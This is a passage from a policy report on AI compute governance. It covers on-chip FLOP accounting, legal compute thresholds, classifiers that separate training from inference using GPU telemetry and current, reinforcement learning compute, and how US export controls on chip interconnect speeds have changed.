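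The flexHEG design addresses a different problem, which is how to add up the work of many accelerators without counting any of it twice. A checking processor sits on the path of all data that enters or leaves each accelerator. It keeps a log of every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in four steps:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again, which deletes any stored data.
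2. The checking processor creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the processor puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving processor reads the log and adds any sources it doesn't yet have. If a source is already in its own log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, A receives an entry of 2,000 for itself, which it already has, and a new entry of 1,000 for B, so it adds only the 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

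The log is small enough to send with every message. It stores a 16-byte identifier and a 12-byte count for each accelerator, so a log covering a million accelerators takes up about 30 megabytes, while accelerators usually exchange gigabytes. Data from outside the cluster, such as training text, gets its own entry with a hash, a short fingerprint that an auditor can later match to data they have inspected. When a result leaves the cluster, a signed certificate containing the log can go with it, so inspectors can combine several results without double counting.

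All of this bookkeeping works in any number format. Only each processor's count of its own accelerator's work depends on the format, and Petrie and Aarne leave open how to obtain that count. They suggest performance counters, a scan of the code that the accelerator runs, or an estimate from power use. Scanning the code looks the most robust to format changes because the instructions show which format the chip uses, although the processor still has to recognise new instructions. Estimating from power use is the least robust because the energy per operation changes with the format. Whichever method the designers choose, all the accelerators have to count in the same unit, because a log entry has only one number for each source and a sum of plain and bit-weighted counts would be meaningless.

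New formats may also make the local count harder to check. Petrie and Aarne propose that the checking processor repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the answers. But NVIDIA's 4-bit method rounds some numbers up or down at random, to stop small errors from building up in one direction. The checking processor would need those random choices to reproduce the answer exactly. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that, in general, checks become difficult when a result depends on something inside the accelerator that the processor can't access.

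### How the law counts

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations and doesn't mention width in defining them, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations," again of any width. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. California's inclusion of integer operations matters because chips can do AI arithmetic in integer formats too, and the EU's definition leaves open whether those operations count.

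Switching to 4-bit therefore doesn't take a model below either threshold. It does reduce the chip-hours needed to reach them, and the example run would need only half as many with Hu's fastest method.

The method of estimation matters more than the definition. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can calculate compute from the model's architecture, as in the formula above, or from hardware use. The number format makes no difference to the first method. The second multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved, so it is correct only if the peak speed and the share refer to the same format. Combining a Blackwell chip's 4-bit peak with a share of its 16-bit peak would make the total four to six times too high, and the opposite mistake would make it too low by the same factor.

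EU regulators have some chance of catching such mistakes. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, and must give both their estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The example run would be above the EU's threshold on any of the estimates. It is just above California's threshold of 10²⁶ by a true count, but a chip-hours estimate that assumed 16-bit speed would put it well below.

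Developers can't reduce their training compute total by converting a finished model to a narrower format. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU count for a compressed model includes the computation that went into the original. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A meter that only counts operations can't produce these totals by itself, because it can't distinguish training operations from others.

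## Can a monitor still tell training from inference?

A monitor can usually tell training from inference on a single NVIDIA chip, and software updates can probably keep it accurate as new NVIDIA chips arrive. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because much of the computing time goes to inference, generating text that is used to train the model. Even if a monitor labeled all of this work correctly, a regulator could underestimate how much computation went into training.

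Training thresholds depend on distinguishing training from inference, and some proposed treaties depend on it even more. These treaties would restrict large training runs but not inference, so inspectors would have to know which one a data centre is doing.

### Why the two look different

Training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Two are for the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and four are for the backward pass, which traces the error back through the network. Inference needs only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token. Unlike inference, training also runs an optimizer step after each batch of tokens, which uses the results to change the model's weights.

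Power draw may not show whether a chip is training or doing inference. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, but a chip that is training may process a third as many tokens and draw about the same power. The timing of the work is often a better clue. Training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step, sometimes for weeks. In inference, the chip first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once ("prefill"), and then generates the answer one token at a time ("decode"). The arithmetic units spend much of decode waiting for data from memory, but they are busy during prefill, as they are in training.

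This similarity rules out some simple tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how many operations an H100 performed for each byte it moved to or from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, 101 (35%) fell within the range for training.

### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari instead built a classifier that tracks a chip's behaviour over time. It uses nine readings: processor activity, memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the server. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation already provides these readings to software on the server, so the classifier itself needs no new chip hardware. None of the readings reveals the model's weights or training data.

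The pair recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The GPUs ranged from a laptop chip to the B200 and covered four generations, from Ampere to Blackwell. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their software divided each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, including averages, variability and how regularly a reading rose and fell. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then labelled each window as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't seen, and its accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows.

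To test the classifier on new hardware, Rahman and Tajdari held out each of the nine GPU models in turn and trained on the other eight. In their results table, the classifier scored 99.8% on the B200 and 100% on every other model, though their text gives 99.4% for the B200. This is good evidence that the classifier can still work when the chip changes.

Training the classifier on eight GPUs and testing it on the ninth gives weaker evidence about future generations. The ninth GPU probably ran many of the same workloads as the other eight, and in most cases the training data included another chip from its generation. The exception was the RTX 4050, the only Ada Lovelace chip, but even then the training data included both older and newer chips. A regulator monitoring Rubin GPUs on the day they arrived would have training data only from older chips.

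The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on which chips its training data comes from. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another stayed above 90%. A regulator would therefore want to train on recordings from several data-centre chips and add recordings from each new chip model as it comes out. That requires access to the new chips and some computing time, but the regulator can update the classifier without changing anything on the chips already in use.

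### What a 3% error rate means for 100,000 chips

The classifier mislabelled 3.06% of non-training windows as training. At that rate, if a company had 100,000 accelerators running only inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,060 of them in each 30-second window. That adds up to about 8.8 million false flags a day.

Inspectors could ignore a chip until the classifier had flagged it several times in a row. If each error were independent of the last, the chance of five in a row would be 0.0306⁵, or about 1 in 37 million, and the company's chips would cause only seven or eight false alarms a day. But the errors probably aren't independent, because some kinds of inference may look like training for as long as they run. At the other extreme, if the classifier were always wrong about 3.06% of the company's jobs and always right about the rest, the same 3,060 chips would stay flagged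 all day, and waiting for repeated flags would not help.

False alarms also make it harder to find the chips that are actually training. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were training a model, the classifier would catch about 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,029 others, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. A frontier run should be easier to pick out because it would keep thousands of connected chips flagged at once for weeks.

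The classifier produces a probability, and its user partly controls the number of false alarms by choosing how high that probability must be before the classifier flags a chip. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company, which might have to question a legitimate customer over each one.

### Measuring the current from outside

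The built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so they are useful against an uncooperative operator only if something protects them from tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. The probe took about 10 million measurements a second for five seconds at a time.

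The study's 930 recordings of ordinary work covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Each model was recorded during inference and three kinds of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The study's classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

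The optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. It mostly moves data to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so the current is quieter while it runs. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and the classifier did almost as well when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 measurements. A much simpler sensor might therefore be enough.

This is promising for a monitor that has to last, since all current training methods must update the weights on some chip, whichever company made it. But the signal's shape depends on the hardware. A chip with faster memory, for example, would probably finish the step sooner. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so they don't know how well their classifier would work on others.

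A change of workload can cause classification errors even when the type of chip stays the same. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from an H200. The recordings were of a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters, and were made at a different sampling rate. One classifier mislabelled 2.4% of the recordings of prefill, the stage when the chip processes a prompt, as training. The other, which Gargiulo and Kulp had also trained on examples of disguised training, mislabelled all of them, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly accused an honest operator of training.

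### Checking for declared work

Kimpson instead proposes testing whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The operator lists the chip's permitted workloads, and inspectors record the current it draws while running each one. Software trained on these recordings then raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows of later measurements look different.

Kimpson tried this on an H200 that was allowed to process prompts, generate text or sit idle. On the day of the test, the chip sometimes switched between permitted inference and training. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, although it had been given no examples of training. It should therefore handle new training methods better than an ordinary classifier would.

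New kinds of inference can trigger false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Leaving out prefill had a similar effect. Inspectors would have to make new recordings whenever an operator added a workload that looked different, and cloud companies add new models often. Kimpson did not test how the amount of recording grows with the number of workloads.

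Recordings can also go out of date without any change in the workload. A reference taken from about four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of the same run, but 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions.

The full monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour, which could be too many. But one alarm is far too little data to estimate a rate, and the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. Inspectors would need much longer tests on chips that were busy serving customers.

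An alarm from this monitor means only that a chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the chip ran undeclared scientific-style calculations. It also flagged a training run in which Kimpson discarded every weight update, so the model learned nothing.

### Finding out whether a chip is busy

It may be possible to tell how busy a chip is without trusting its readings or attaching a probe. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) gave GPUs small computing puzzles while they were running language models. The busier the chip was, the longer it took to answer.

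Monfared and colleagues also tested how full a chip's memory was. They stored a 60-gigabyte block of random data on an H100 and, at random times, asked for a calculation that used it. A 72-billion-parameter language model did not fit beside the block, so part of the block moved to the server's memory and the answers took longer. With the entire block in the server's memory, each answer took over 350 milliseconds longer than with the block on the chip.

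These tests show how busy a chip is, but they don't separate training from inference. Inspectors might use them to check a claim that a chip is idle, but someone would first have to decide how slow an answer must be to count as suspicious on each type of chip. Monfared and colleagues left those limits to future work and did not measure error rates. Most of the puzzles also used extra power and slowed the chip's normal work, while the memory test used little power but took up a large part of the memory.

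### The missing tests

All of these experiments used NVIDIA GPUs. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips would need their own recordings, and a classifier that uses built-in readings would also need each maker to provide equivalent ones.

The experiments were also much smaller than frontier training runs. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once and trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the current-probe studies each used one GPU. Larger runs may well be easier to recognise because their chips have to exchange data in regular patterns, but there is no direct evidence at that scale.

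The studies also leave gaps in the workloads they cover. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many users at once, which large AI services do constantly. Gargiulo and Kulp's training runs were all fine-tuning. Accuracy also drops when someone deliberately disguises training. Kimpson tested training and inference on the same chip, but none of these studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, which combines the two in a single job.

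### Training that is mostly inference

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training. Each round has four steps:

1. The model generates several answers to each task in a batch.
2. A program or another model scores the answers.
3. The developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The new weights go to the chips that generate answers, and the next round begins.

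Only the third step needs a backward pass, and it is often not the longest step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time in each round. In its own smaller test, generation took 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes per round for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

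A classifier with 30-second windows would therefore correctly label at least 30 windows as inference before the next weight update. If the same chips did all the work and generation took 70% of the time, a perfect classifier would label 70% of the run as inference. If a developer uses separate chips for generation, those chips may never perform a backward pass, and some could be designed only for inference.

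Shares of time exaggerate generation's share of the operations, though, because the arithmetic units do less while they wait for memory. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the total computation into generation, weight updates and scoring:

F(total) = F(generation) + F(updates) + F(scoring)

Generating or scoring a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes roughly six. If the developer trains the model once on each answer and scores the answers with a simple program, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25%. Generation can still take 70% of the time if the chips perform about seven times as many operations per second during updates.

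The split changes when developers throw away some of the answers or use another AI model to score them:

| How the developer trains | Generation | Scoring | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from every answer, scores with a simple program | 25% | About 0% | 75% |
| Learns from half the answers, scores with a simple program | 40% | About 0% | 60% |
| Learns from every answer, scores with a model of equal size | 20% | 20% | 60% |
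| Learns from half the answers, scores with a model of equal size | 29% | 29% | 43% |

In the last case, a meter that counted only the weight updates would miss more than half of the computation. The missed share may be even larger for some newer methods. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes scoring models that write out their reasoning before giving a score, which adds more inference.

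How much this matters depends on reinforcement learning's share of development compute, which developers rarely publish. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives figures for one complete set of models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the total, and most of that went to generating answers. The figures leave out text that the developer generated in advance as training data, which is also inference. Ignoring all inference would therefore have understated the chip-hours for these models by between 8% and 17%, plus the omitted data generation. Inference's share could be much higher for frontier models, since longer reasoning and tasks with many steps require more generation.

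A regulator could deal with this by counting every operation in a reinforcement learning job, whether it is training or inference. California's threshold already includes reinforcement learning in a model's total, so the generation step would presumably count. But it is difficult to tell which inference belongs to the job. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate these answers with the same software they use to serve customers. Inference for reinforcement learning does differ in some ways. For example, the weights change after every round, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest answers. A future classifier might learn to recognise these patterns, but developers are working to remove the waiting because it wastes money.

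Part of the distinction between training and inference depends on how a model's output is used, which a monitor can't determine from the chip's behaviour. The same model could write the same answer for a customer, for a safety test or for next month's training data, and the computation would be identical. The developer may not decide until later whether to train on it. Regulators would therefore need records of where the text went, which no improvement to a classifier could replace.

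A rule that bans training altogether would be easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning still has to update the weights somewhere, so a monitor that covers all of a developer's chips could detect that some training is happening, though measuring how much would be much harder.

### Capability without more training

Training thresholds also miss what a finished model gains from extra inference, which lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work as an agent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the consequences for regulation, gives the example of a capability that might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10²⁴ in one that does much more computation for each answer.

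Some researchers conclude that training thresholds are becoming less meaningful. Ansari cites Sara Hooker's argument that these thresholds leave out inference and depend on a stable relationship between training compute and risk that the evidence doesn't support. Better training methods weaken the relationship further. According to figures Ansari cites, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

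The usual reply is that thresholds are still a good way to choose which models to examine more closely. Ansari accepts this, as do several researchers in the review, who also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Extra inference does not fully replace training, because the model has to be good enough to make use of it. The developers with the largest training runs can also afford a lot of inference.

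The economics support this reply for widely used models. Suppose a developer stops training a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10²⁴ FLOP and has it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer. Each answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the computation saved compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is enough for about 5 billion answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users could use that up within weeks, so its owner would have good reason to train for longer, but a small team with a few thousand very hard problems would not. Training thresholds are therefore likely to keep catching the biggest general-purpose models, but they could miss a model that a few people use intensively.

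### Rules for inference itself

None of the EU, US and UK measures that Ansari reviewed sets a threshold for inference. Adding inference computation to a training total would not work well, because serving many customers quickly raises the total without making the model more capable. A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, and would reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in 50 days even if every answer were a single sentence. The computation used for one task would be a better guide to capability, but a chip's meter doesn't detect where one task ends and the next begins.

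The company that provides the model often does know. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern inference, most of which rely on the provider's software:

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Counting tokens for each request, limiting the rate of requests, suspending a customer |
| Near-term | 2 | Attesting that inference ran in a protected part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
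| Speculative | 1 | Measuring energy use for each request |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider already uses the underlying feature. The ratings are fairly consistent, since a second person who rated seven of the mechanisms agreed with Ansari on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Providers already record, for example, how many tokens each request uses, often including hidden reasoning tokens, because they charge for them. Multiplying this count by twice the number of active parameters gives a rough estimate of the computation used. When a new kind of workload appears, the provider can change what it records with a software update, while changing a counter built into the chip might require new hardware.

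This flexibility depends on the provider's cooperation. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a customer with few resources, but 17 inadequate and three partly protective against a state that runs its own inference. The mechanisms also don't cover people who run models on their own computers.

Privacy is a further obstacle, because monitoring individual requests can expose what members of the public ask, whereas monitoring a training run mainly exposes what a developer is doing. Ansari compares monitoring requests to communications surveillance and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow enough detail for effective enforcement.

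On-chip mechanisms could help where providers won't cooperate. In the April taxonomy, Ansari suggested that a flexHEG might prove that a chip had not performed certain operations, which could allow limits on inference as well as training. Such a limit could apply to a chip's total work, so a monitor would not need to tell training from inference. But it would restrict a company serving millions of short requests just as much as one using the same amount of computation on a single hard problem.

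## What happens to rules and monitors tied to the links between chips?

In October 2022 the US government began using the speed of the links between chips to help decide which accelerators needed a licence for sale to China. It dropped this test about 13 months later, because NVIDIA had produced chips with slower links that were almost as good for AI. A similar limit built into the chips themselves could become outdated just as quickly and would be harder to correct. Monitors that inspect the traffic on the links have to keep up as the links get faster.

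### Why links seemed a good thing to regulate

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator. The weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model take up 2,000 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 25 H100s just to hold them. Training takes many more. Developers usually train several copies of the model on different data, and after each batch the copies exchange their results so that they all make the same changes to their weights. Chips that share one copy exchange data even more often, several times within each layer.

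The interconnect, meaning the links that carry this data, has several levels. NVIDIA's NVLink connects the GPUs in a server or rack, a slower network connects the racks, and PCIe connects each GPU to its server's main processor.

A limit on these links could therefore restrict large training runs without affecting people who use one or a few chips. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 applied the same reasoning to whole data centres. According to Ansari, it required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 100 gigabits per second of networking and 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 100,000 H100s.

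### The 2022 limit and the chips that met it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its first thresholds for AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), and they took effect on 21 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its links could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total across all inputs and outputs in both directions, and if its processing speed multiplied by bit width was at least 4,800.

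BIS's link test excluded traffic to and from volatile memory, the working memory beside the processor, so it didn't limit a chip's memory bandwidth. The test also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the prohibited speed, so a company couldn't comply by slowing the links with a setting that someone could later reverse.

NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. Little else changed, according to its published specifications. The H20 and H200 in the table came later.

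| Chip | Total Processing Performance (TPP) | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800's PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. The chip therefore stayed below the limit, while its processing performance was more than three times the 4,800 level. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China, Blacklists Chinese* reports that Intel also made a version of its Gaudi 2 accelerator for China.

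SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reported that NVIDIA had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China and that they performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI work. Later events support this. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The model was competitive with leading American ones. The slower links may have required some extra engineering effort and reduced efficiency, but they didn't prevent DeepSeek from training at large scale.

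### Total performance replaces link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached a similar conclusion. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, and it removed the link test from 17 November 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around the parameter this test measured.

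The link test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller, weaker chips to match the power of restricted ones. BIS replaced it with a test of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now fell into the most restricted category if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. For example, a 600 mm² chip with a TPP of 4,000 has a density of 6.7, so it would be restricted despite being below 4,800. According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), the A100's density is 6.04, so BIS set the limit just low enough to include it.

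This was a more durable measure for training because it depended on how much arithmetic the chips could do, however they were connected. But it still did not include memory bandwidth.

### Inference makes memory matter more

NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but faster memory and full-speed links. Its TPP was 2,368, just under another 2023 threshold of 2,400, above which BIS applied lighter restrictions to chips of moderate density.

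The H20 was poorly suited to training but good at inference, and Verdict, citing Bloomberg, described it similarly. To generate a token, a chip has to read all the active weights from memory. A 70-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H100 can read at most 48 times a second and an H20 at most 57. The H20 could therefore generate text slightly faster for a single user. The H100 does better when it serves many users at once, because it can use each reading of the weights for all of them.

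BIS first controlled fast memory itself in December 2024. The rule covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips used in accelerators, that could move more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. All high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded this limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gave two reasons for the control: faster processors can't reach their full speed without faster memory, which is critical to training and inference at scale, and China's own accelerators relied on imported memory. BIS again limited speed per unit of area instead of total speed, so that a chip maker couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller memory stacks. But the rule covered only memory sold separately, so it didn't affect memory already inside an accelerator such as the H20.

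On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof," according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs as US gov't chokes off*. This made link speed a criterion again, 17 months after BIS had removed it from the general rule. The government was worried that buyers might use the chips in supercomputers, where fast links matter a great deal. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the government signalled it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce.

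The January 2026 licensing rule uses TPP and memory bandwidth as criteria but sets no maximum link speed. Exporters must still report the link speed, and an independent American laboratory must confirm it on a sample of the chips. A US tariff on certain advanced chips, introduced alongside the rule, also uses TPP and memory bandwidth, according to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*. The rule followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny applications for such sales.

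Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's announcement that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology." The 2023 and 2024 changes did so, because BIS was responding to what chips could do. The 2026 change was mainly a trade decision. The H200 was no less capable than before, and BIS set the limits high enough to include it and AMD's MI325X.

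The 2026 definitions cover newer systems that let a chip use memory elsewhere in the rack, which blurs the line between memory and links. BIS requires exporters to count any bandwidth to memory in either the memory total or the link total, so none of it goes unreported. However, the link total excludes connections between chips in the same package. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already join two large pieces of silicon this way, and as packages grow, more traffic that once crossed an external link will drop out of the total. The exclusion has little effect now, but it would matter if BIS limited link speeds again.

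### Building the limit into the chip

Some researchers have proposed enforcing a link limit in the hardware. The best-known version is "Fixed Set," from the research institute RAND. Each accelerator would have a list of authorised partners and would exchange data at full speed only with them. An exporter could then sell chips in small groups that worked normally but that a buyer couldn't combine into a large cluster. The chips would still need to communicate outside their group, so the design could allow a slow connection of perhaps 1 GB/s for that.

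A cap like this would seriously hinder ordinary training. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model with each copy on a group of eight H100s. After each batch, a copy has to share about 60 gigabytes of results, or 7.5 gigabytes per chip. A typical data-centre network gives each chip about 50 GB/s, so this takes 0.15 seconds. At 1 GB/s it takes 7.5 seconds. If each copy processes 32,000 tokens per batch, the calculations take only about 2 seconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

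The limit on group size may go out of date sooner than the speed limit. A standard H100 server connects eight GPUs by NVLink, while NVIDIA's GB200 racks connect 72. Companies use these racks to both train and serve large models, so a limit of eight chips that seemed generous in 2023 would now interfere with ordinary inference. A regulator could enlarge the groups remotely if the list of chips in each group were stored in firmware or a signed licence, but the owner would need new chips if the manufacturer had fixed the list permanently.

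Changing the speed limit is harder to get right, even if it is also in firmware, because the regulator has to know how much bandwidth a large training run needs, and that amount has been falling.

### Training across slow links

Developers can reduce the traffic between groups of chips by letting each group train separately for many steps before combining their results. In 2023, Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that matched ordinary training on a small language model while communicating 500 times less. The largest model in its tests had 400 million parameters.

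Others have since trained much larger models this way. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens using computers on three continents. In 2026 Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is at most about 0.6 GB/s, less than a 1 GB/s cap would allow a single chip. Developers trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model also from 2026, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

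So far, the largest training runs use fast networks. Covenant-72B, by comparison, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a fourteenth of what NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Leading developers keep building bigger data centres and buying racks with faster links, which they would have little reason to do if slow connections worked as well. Some train across several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models, but they connect the sites with fast private networks.

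However, this is only weak evidence about how well a cap would work. Leading developers use fast links because they can buy them, and a developer who couldn't would accept some loss of efficiency. The size of models trained over slow links has also grown 180-fold since 2023. A cap built into new chips would take roughly four to eight years to spread, so its designers would have to predict how much bandwidth training will need in the early 2030s. A cap would probably still make frontier training slower and more expensive, but relying on it to make such training impossible would be unwise.

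Link limits constrain inference even less. Each copy of a model can answer requests without exchanging data with the other copies, so a company can serve more users by adding small groups of chips. The same applies to the answer-generating stage of reinforcement learning, where chips need new weights only once a round.

### Monitors that sit on the link

A monitor can be useful even if no rule limits the link. Reading the H100's existing traffic counters barely slows the chip, but the counters measure only how much data passed, not what it was or where it went.

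The flexHEG's checking processor sits in the path of the data, so it can inspect messages and block any that break a rule. But the link can then run no faster than the processor. A processor built for the H100's 900 GB/s would halve the link speed of a chip with 1,800 GB/s links. A firmware update could enable the processor to recognise new kinds of message, but it couldn't double the speed of the circuits that receive and send the data.

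Petrie and Aarne want their design to have little effect on link speed or delay. As a rough guide, they consider a cost increase of 1–2% acceptable in typical scenarios, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if there is strong high-level support.

Encrypting data so that nobody can read or alter it between chips is one of the larger overheads. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 3% of the chip's computing power for NVLink, 11% for memory and 0.5% for PCIe. (Their PCIe formula repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the correct figure of 128 GB/s gives roughly the result they state.) Encrypting NVLink and PCIe would fit within the 5% they would accept for regulation. Encrypting memory as well would bring the total to 14.5%, which would need much stronger support.

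The cost is proportional to the amount of data, so it rises with link speed, but newer chips also have more computing power to spare. NVIDIA's published speeds for its next two generations give a rough idea of the balance, if encrypting each byte takes the same amount of computation as on the H100:

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink speed (GB/s) | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 8,000 | 22,000 |
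| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Cost of encrypting NVLink | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Cost of encrypting memory | 11% | 12% | 18% |

NVLink has become faster at about the same rate as 16-bit arithmetic, so encrypting its traffic would still take up 3% of a chip's 16-bit computing power. Memory bandwidth has grown faster, largely because inference needs it, and encrypting memory traffic would take up almost a fifth of Rubin's 16-bit computing power. Both shares would be smaller if measured against 4-bit speed, which has risen more. Dedicated encryption circuits could also become more efficient.

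A stable percentage is reassuring only if the chip maker builds the encryption into each new generation. NVIDIA has done this for NVLink since Blackwell. An outside company that makes a separate monitor has to redesign it each time the link speed doubles, and may get the specifications late. The processor also has to inspect the data as well as encrypt it. Ansari considers it an open question how much performance would be lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor.

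The number of link designs is growing. NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, and Google's TPUs use a different one. In April 2025, a group of companies including AMD, Google and Microsoft published UALink, an open standard for connecting up to 1,024 accelerators. Two months later, another industry group published Ultra Ethernet, a standard for the larger networks between racks. Common standards could eventually make monitoring easier, because one monitor design could work with accelerators from several companies. For now, they mean that designers have more kinds of link to support, and a monitor made for NVLink would not work on any of the others.

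## Does attestation carry over to new chips, new firmware and new cryptography?

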